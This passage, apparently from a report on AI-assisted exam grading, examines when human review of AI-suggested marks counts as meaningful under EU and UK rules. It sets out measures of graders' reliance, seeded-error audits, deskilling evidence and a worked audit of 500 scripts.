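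Formal authority can also be useless in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that just adding a person does not ensure better outcomes. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes one of the report's examples, in which advisers were allowed to override a system's classifications but often could not intervene effectively because they had too much work, too little training and unclear guidelines. A teaching assistant who has to return 200 scripts by morning is in much the same position.

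In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) looked at lenders' practice and did not treat their formal freedom to ignore a credit score as decisive. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which maintained that its clients made the actual decisions. The court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German court's description of lenders' behaviour, in which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

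A student whose teacher nearly always adopts the suggested score could argue that the AI's score is the real decision. The ruling concerned credit and contracts, so a court might not extend it to grading. A teacher can also read the student's answer, and may agree with the AI's score because it is correct. If the teacher recorded a first mark of 14 before the AI's 14 appeared, that would be strong evidence that the AI's score did not determine the grade.

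The SCHUFA case also concerned explanations, because the company refused to disclose how it weighted the information in its scores, citing trade secrecy. The German court pointed out that lenders could not explain the weighting because they did not know it. A school that buys a grading system could have the same difficulty when a student asks why an answer lost marks, though a teacher who has read the answer can at least give their own reasons.

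### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations which cases count as meaningful involvement.

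Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, are more permissive than the old ones. An organisation may now automate significant decisions, except in some restricted cases, such as decisions that use sensitive personal data. When it does, it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Data protection law therefore does not generally stop a British university from letting an AI settle a grade, but students must be able to have a person review it.

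In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "awarding grades" among the decisions that may have significant effects. Under the guidance, meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer who has the authority to change the result, understands the system's limitations and takes into account the data behind the decision. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved.

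The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the draft rules out relying on occasional spot checks. So if a teacher opens only the scripts that an AI flags, the other grades are solely automated. Blind grading of a random sample would not make the remaining grades human decisions, and approving a batch of scores unread would not meet the criteria. A human regrade after an appeal is a required safeguard, but it comes too late to make the original decision a human one.

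The ICO's approach tests reviewers' behaviour more directly than Article 14 does. Its 2019 guidance warned that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendations. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), routine agreement without a real assessment could make a decision solely automated. Graders can still agree with the AI after a real assessment, but the university needs a record for each script showing that the assessment took place, and graders need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overruling the AI.

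An organisation's own description of its oversight, such as a school policy that promises "a human in the loop", is poor evidence that a human is meaningfully involved. In the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 per cent of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs, and 67 per cent report significant checking. But when the ICO examined recruitment, it found that many employers described their tools as decision support although often no human was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

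The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

### AI as the sole marker of an exam

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, is stricter than the data protection regulator. Using AI alone to determine a student's mark breaks Ofqual's rules, according to its January 2026 working paper *Principles of AI use in marking*, which restates a position from 2024. The rule does not cover university degrees, which Ofqual does not regulate.

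Exam boards recruit and pay human examiners to mark all written GCSE and A level papers, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). Gateway Qualifications, a smaller awarding organisation, bans the use of AI as the sole marker in all its qualifications, including those marked by a school or college (*AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*). It bases the ban on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who uses criteria to judge what a learner has achieved.

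The word "sole" allows for AI assistance. Ofqual's definition includes people who review marking, so a teacher who checks an AI's marks could qualify as the assessor if they judge the work against the criteria. A teacher who approves the marks without judging the work would not. A board could show compliance by keeping the examiner's own marks and notes on each script. Recording only the name of a qualified examiner would show that someone had the power to judge the work, but not that they did.

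Ofqual is more open to AI that checks human marking. Saxton, a former chief regulator, saw a place for it in quality assurance and "spotting errors", according to Schools Week's *Ofqual*. The AI Act treats a similar use more lightly. In 2026 the current chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received their mark. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that he warned appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker. Students can currently request a second human review, but if AI had marked the answer, that review might be the first time a person had read it.

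Ofqual forbids AI from marking alone, but in Texas a scoring engine alone marks most written answers on state tests. The state exercises human control mainly over the engine, by randomly checking its scores. These checks test the engine's accuracy across thousands of answers, which Ofqual's rule does not require for an AI that assists an examiner. However, they do not ensure that a person has read any particular child's essay.

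## How to measure whether the human grader really decides

Suppose an AI proposes marks for 100 scripts and gets 12 of them wrong. A careful grader corrects exactly those 12. A careless grader overrides 12 marks at random, which on average fixes one or two wrong marks and spoils ten or eleven right ones. Both graders accept 88 per cent of the AI's marks, but the careful grader ends up with 100 correct marks and the careless one with about 79, fewer than the 88 that were correct before the review.

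Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the arithmetic behind this for decisions with two possible answers. Accuracy after review is the share of correct acceptances plus the share of correct overrides. The AI's own accuracy is the share of correct acceptances plus the share of wrong overrides, because a wrong override replaces an answer that was right. Subtracting one from the other gives

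gain from review = correct overrides − wrong overrides.

The override rate is the sum of those two quantities, so it is not enough to calculate the difference between them. In the example, an override rate of 12 per cent is compatible with a final accuracy anywhere from 76 to 100 per cent. With marks out of 20, a grader can also replace a wrong score with another wrong one.

An auditor needs to know both how strongly the suggested score affects the final mark and whether graders can tell good suggestions from bad ones, because a grader may follow an excellent AI closely and still catch its occasional blunders.

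### How far the suggestion moves the mark

If the software stored the grader's first mark before showing the AI's score, the auditor can calculate the weight of advice for each script as (final mark − first mark) / (suggested score − first mark). With a first mark of 7, a suggestion of 5 and a final mark of 6, it is 0.5. The formula is undefined when the first mark and the suggestion are the same, and it is crude when they are one mark apart, because a grader who uses whole marks can only keep the first mark or adopt the AI's. Dividing the total marks moved towards the AI's scores by the total gap between first marks and suggestions, across all scripts, gives a steadier figure.

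An average weight of 0.5 could come from a grader who always moves halfway to the AI's suggestion, or from one who adopts half the suggestions and ignores the rest. The average also doesn't show whether the grader was right to move. The grader in the example moved too little if the answer deserved a 5, and should not have moved if it deserved a 7. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same point about the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer.

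In suggestion-first grading there is no first mark, but an auditor can still measure causal influence by randomly varying the suggested score on the same piece of work:

influence = (average final mark with the higher suggestion − average final mark with the lower one) / (higher suggestion − lower suggestion).

Suppose forty teachers mark copies of one answer. Half see a suggested score of 10 and give 11.3 on average, while the other half see 14 and give 12.9. The average marks differ by 1.6 and the suggestions by 4, so the influence is 1.6 / 4, or 0.4. A value of 0 would mean that the suggestion made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that the teachers gave the suggested score unchanged.

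A course in which only one person marks each script can randomly raise some of the AI's suggested marks by one and lower others by one. If final marks typically differ from the AI's original score by 1.2, then 200 scripts would be enough to measure the influence to within about 0.17. But good graders often disagree by a mark, so they have little reason to resist a change that small. The Brussels mathematics graders, for example, seem to have accepted small differences and overruled large ones. The auditor should therefore try changes of several sizes, preferably on copies of old scripts so that no student's grade is affected.

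None of the grading experiments described here measured influence on people in this way. The Greek survey varied only the stated source of the suggested mark, and the graders in Kapetanovic's experiment were language models. High influence is worrying when graders follow a large and obvious error as readily as a small difference.

### Whether graders follow the right suggestions

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to score this ability. People decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. The measure uses only cases in which exactly one of the two, the person's first decision or the AI's advice, was right. It has two parts, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes as fractions equivalent to these:

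relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = first answers kept / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a teacher's first mark was wrong and the AI's was right on 20 scripts, and the teacher switched to the AI's mark on 12 of them. On another 10 scripts, the teacher's first mark was right and the AI's was wrong, and the teacher kept the first mark on 8. Relative AI reliance is 60 per cent and relative self-reliance is 80 per cent. This teacher is fairly good at keeping correct marks but often rejects the AI's corrections.

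Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. That makes sense for measuring reliance, but it also removes every error the teacher and the AI share. The measure needs a reference mark for each script and a rule for how close a mark must be to count as right. Even then, a first mark of 11 and a suggestion of 15 may both be wrong when the answer deserves 13.

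When graders haven't marked the work before seeing the AI's suggestion, an auditor can count how often they reject wrong suggestions and how often they keep right ones. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this simpler approach for studying ordinary workflows, in which people rarely decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. However, a grader who keeps a right suggestion might have given the same mark without it.

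Separate counts of how often people accept right advice and override wrong advice can change the interpretation of an experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably improve people's ability to catch errors. People correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer's own experiment with 200 participants, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

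*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons a person might do badly: following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose a teacher and an AI disagree on 100 answers, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 tidy answers but only 15 of the 50 that contain crossed-out working. If the teacher always follows the AI, 60 marks will be correct. If the teacher follows it on the tidy answers and keeps their own mark on the others, 45 + 35, or 80, will be correct, the best anyone could expect from this information.

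Now suppose the teacher follows the AI on 20 tidy answers and 10 messy ones, and ends up with about 52 correct marks. A teacher who followed the AI only 30 times could have reached 64 by choosing tidy answers every time. Of the 28 marks lost, 16 (80 − 64) therefore come from following the AI too seldom, and 12 (64 − 52) from poor choices about when to follow it. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two judges could have added, here 80 − 60:

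reliance loss = (80 − 64) / 20 = 0.8

discrimination loss = (64 − 52) / 20 = 0.6

Telling the teacher how accurate the AI is might reduce the reliance loss, while the discrimination loss calls for a clearer display or a stronger reason to look closely. The method needs first marks, reference marks and many disputed scripts, so it suits a research team or a whole university better than a single course. It also assumes that teachers choose one of the two marks, but they can settle on a mark in between.

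Most of what researchers know about these measures comes from people with no stake in the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which used lay people or online workers. The studies also used different measures, and few followed how reliance develops over time. A department therefore has no normal score for teachers to compare its own staff with.

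### Re-marking, reading time and appeals

In a blind re-marking audit, another reader marks a random sample of scripts without seeing the suggested score or the final mark. If that reading supplies the reference mark, then

value of review = average distance of suggested scores from the reference − average distance of final marks from the reference.

If the suggested scores differed from a new reader's marks by 0.9 on average and the final marks differed by 0.7, the graders brought the marks 0.2 closer to the reader's. The re-marked sample has to include scripts on which the grader accepted the suggestion, because those contain the errors that nobody caught. Re-marking can also uncover mistakes that the grader and the AI share, provided the new reader doesn't share them too. Two independent readers give a better reference than one.

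Re-marking measures how accurate the grades are, but it doesn't measure how much control the grader had over them. If the AI is excellent, a grader who approves everything unread will also produce accurate grades.

Reading time gives some evidence of whether the grader decides the score. At 250 words a minute, an 800-word essay takes just over three minutes to read, so a grader who approves its score after 20 seconds has not read it. A long time on screen proves much less, because graders who know that the software enforces a minimum time can just wait. A fair comparison uses each grader's own times on scripts marked without an AI suggestion, and covers the whole batch instead of a single fast approval.

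Appeals are easy to track and come from students, who have the most reason to care about their marks. For each successful appeal, the auditor can check whether the grader accepted a wrong suggestion or introduced the error. But appeals rarely reveal marks that are too high, and their number depends on how much information students get and how easy it is to complain.

### Seeded errors

The most direct way to test whether graders catch wrong suggestions is to plant some. Exam boards in England have long monitored their examiners in a similar way. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). The marking software then places these answers, called seeds, in an examiner's allocation at times the examiner doesn't know. An examiner whose mark is too far from the definitive one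 may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. Examiners for the Welsh board WJEC mark eight seeds for each question, according to its *Marking quality assurance process*.

Exam boards test how accurately a grader marks alone by using seeds, which are scripts whose proper mark is already known. To test how well the grader supervises an AI, the auditor attaches a wrong suggested score to such a script. A grader who marks accurately alone could still fail this second test by deferring to the AI's score.

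The correct mark has to be well established, which is hard for essays. Dickens reported in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* that Ofqual's seeds showed nearly half of English Literature candidates did not get the definitive grade on a particular paper. Exam boards therefore allow a tolerance. Tes, a British education magazine, gives the example of a 20-mark question on which 13, 14, 15 and 16 all count as correct and 12 does not. A suggestion of 12 would be a poor seed for that answer, because a good grader might let it stand. Suggestions of 10 and 19 would be fairer tests, because each is three marks outside the accepted range.

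The error should also look like one the AI would make. A seed can copy the mistakes AlGhamdi found, such as giving credit for keywords when the student shows no understanding. The comment has to support the wrong score, because if it praises a strong argument beside a mark of 10, the grader can spot the contradiction without reading the student's work. The auditor should place the seeds at random throughout the batch, including near the end, when graders are tired.

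A seeded error counts as caught only if the final mark falls within the accepted range. If the AI suggests 10 and the accepted range starts above 12, a grader who enters 12 has overridden the AI, but the student's mark is still too low, so the auditor should record partial corrections separately. The test also needs scripts with known marks and correct suggestions. Without them, a grader who rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score.

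Harsh and lenient errors need separate counts because, as the Greek survey and the Michigan interviews suggest, graders may catch one kind more readily than the other. Suppose graders catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, or 80 per cent. They could have caught all 15 harsh errors but only 9 of the 15 lenient ones, and the overall figure would not show that they missed two in five lenient errors.

Small numbers of seeds also leave a lot of uncertainty. Catching 24 of 30 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 63 to 90 per cent. Catching 96 of 120 would narrow it to between 72 and 86 per cent, but few courses could prepare that many seeds in one term. Combining several terms is more practical, as long as the AI and the rubric stay much the same.

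#### Rare errors and the release of grades

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage. None of the grading studies described here tested it, but a grader who has just approved forty good suggestions in a row could easily miss a bad one for the same reason.

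Seeding can make graders look more alert than they usually are. If an AI makes 10 serious errors in 500 scripts, adding 30 seeded errors quadruples the number that graders encounter. They may become suspicious and check more closely, so the catch rate would overstate the share of errors they normally find. If the AI already makes 60 errors, adding 30 increases the number by only half, so graders are less likely to become suspicious. Spreading the seeded errors over several assignments reduces the distortion, but makes the result for each assignment less precise.

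No student should receive a grade that depends on a planted error. Exam boards prevent this by giving the candidate the definitive mark, whatever the examiner awarded. A course can do the same if the software holds all grades until someone outside the grading team has restored the agreed mark on every seeded script. That person must also replace the false comment so that it doesn't reach the student. Graders should know that the course uses seeds, but not which scripts contain them or how many there are.

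### Whether graders can still mark alone

A grader who catches errors this year may be less able to do so after several years of reviewing AI scores. Testing for this takes more than switching the assistant off. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, distinguishes two quantities in a proposed method for studying people who check facts with AI. Applied to grading, they would be:

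tool-removal cost = accuracy with the AI − accuracy without it, at the same stage

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after using the AI − later unaided accuracy after a comparison activity

If a teacher's marks become less accurate on the day the assistant goes down, the teacher may have lost only its help, not any lasting skill. To find lasting change, researchers have to test people later, on new work and without AI, and compare them with similar people who did something else, such as marking by hand. A negative transfer effect may mean only that the AI group improved less than the other group, so researchers also need a test from before people used the AI to show that anyone got worse.

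No long-term study seems to have tested whether teachers who use grading assistants can still mark alone as well as before. The closest is *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* (Wu, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which despite its title did not test unaided skill afterwards. At Hubei University in China, 12 graduate students marked research papers alone and 12 others used an AI that drew on a library of expert guidance, although another passage in the paper describes the same students marking both ways. Each student marked five papers. On a 100-point scale, their marks differed from one expert's by an average of 3.26 points without the AI and 1.22 with it.

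Even that immediate improvement is uncertain, because the published figures conflict. In a separate comparison, the assisted marks differed from the expert's by 0.913 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.784, which gives a typical error (the root mean square) of about 3.89. Elsewhere the paper reports an error of 3.893 for students marking alone and 1.445 for students marking with the AI. One of the comparisons may have used the wrong set of marks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether any benefit lasts.

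#### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures that they performed without it. The estimated fall was 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

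The doctors may have become less watchful, but the study did not randomly assign anyone to use AI. According to published criticisms summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, though a loss of skill might be expected to lower both.

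A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
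|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. These doctors were also gaining ordinary experience over the period.

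Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing of the tests explains the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of vigilance might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a teacher who uses an assistant for weekly homework and marks the final exam alone.

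People might also learn from an AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally, but the study used existing records and included only six doctors.

#### Short experiments on other tasks

Results from shorter experiments differ too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people used AI on 12 problems and then worked without it. They solved fewer of the next problems than a control group and gave up more often. More people seem to have dropped out of the control group, which could exaggerate the gap. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after people lost access to AI, and some of the benefit remained. Both tested people soon afterwards,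 so neither shows what happens over a year.

The way people use the AI may matter more than whether they use it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback intended to make them reflect on their use of an assistant later did about as well alone as people who had never had one. This is a reason to keep some blind-first marking, which makes graders practise the judgment they would otherwise hand over to the AI, although no one has shown that it preserves marking skill.

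A course can test whether its graders' own marking changes over a year of using the assistant. Each grader marks 20 scripts with known reference marks before using the assistant, and a different but equally difficult 20 at the end of the year, both without AI. Half the graders should get the two sets in the opposite order, in case one is harder. If a grader is typically one mark away from the reference, their average difference from the reference has to change by about half a mark before chance is an unlikely explanation. Results for a group of graders are more precise, and a comparison group that marked without AI all year would show how much of any change would have happened anyway.

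### An audit of 500 scripts

For example, five graders in a course might each mark 100 scripts out of 20, usually with the AI's suggested score visible. Before they start, an auditor, who should not grade any of the scripts, chooses 30 at random and has two experienced readers mark them independently. The auditor replaces any script on which the readers disagree by more than the tolerance. These seed scripts are therefore somewhat clearer than ordinary ones, so graders may find them easier to mark correctly.

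The auditor then makes the suggested score too harsh on 15 of these scripts and too lenient on the other 15. Each grader gets three of each kind. Another 50 scripts, ten per grader, are used for blind-first grading, which leaves 420 ordinary scripts with real suggestions.

After marking and before grades go out, the auditor restores the agreed marks on the seeded scripts. The two readers then mark 40 of the ordinary scripts without seeing any earlier mark. Twenty come at random from those where the grader overrode the AI, and 20 from those where the grader accepted its score. The sample is split this way because a plain random sample would contain too few overrides to judge.

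The table shows invented results for two courses with the same override rate.

| Measure | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions overridden, ordinary scripts | 12% | 12% |
| Harsh seeded errors caught | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Lenient seeded errors caught | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Average gap between first marks and AI scores, blind-first scripts | 1.3 marks | 1.3 marks |
| Average gap between final marks and AI scores, ordinary scripts | 0.3 marks | 0.1 marks |
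| Overrides that brought the mark closer to the reference | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Accepted suggestions outside the tolerance | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Scores approved in under a minute, for scripts that take three minutes to read | 5% | 60% |

In both courses, the graders' marks are much closer to the AI's when they can see its scores. In Course A this is acceptable, because the graders still catch 24 of the 30 seeded errors and most of their overrides improve the mark. In Course B they catch 7 of 30 (23 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 41 per cent). Their overrides improve the mark no more than half the time, and the reading times suggest a possible reason.

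Course B's result shows that the graders now have authority in name only. They can change any score, but they let most large errors through, whether the score is too high or too low, and their changes don't improve the marks. If graders catch nine or fewer of 30 seeded errors, the whole confidence interval for their catch rate is below one half, which is a reasonable threshold to set in advance. The choice of threshold is a judgment, and a final exam may deserve a stricter one than a weekly quiz.

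Other combinations of results point to narrower problems. If graders catch the harsh errors but miss the lenient ones, they are supervising the AI in only one direction. If they catch the seeded errors but many accepted scores fall outside the tolerance on re-marking, the seeds may have been too easy to spot, or the graders and the AI may be misapplying the rubric in the same way.

The audit shouldn't be used to judge whether an individual grader is careful, because each grader sees only six seeded errors. A grader who catches 80 per cent of errors in the long run will catch three or fewer out of six about one time in ten. Among five such graders, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will do that badly.

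The audit also takes a lot of time. At six minutes a script, two readers need a combined 14 hours to mark the 30 seeded and 40 re-marked scripts. Marking all 500 by hand would take 50 hours, and the 23 per cent saving from the Brussels study would cut that by 11.5 hours. The audit would use more time than the assistant saves in that course. A department could run the full audit when it adopts an assistant or changes the model, then use a few seeds and a small blind-first sample each term.

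If the result resembles Course B's, reminding graders to be careful is unlikely to be enough. For the next assignment, the course could require a first mark on every script, give each grader fewer scripts, and repeat the seeded test. The auditor should also have people re-mark the current batch before releasing it, since graders exercised little more judgment on the ordinary scripts than on the seeded ones.
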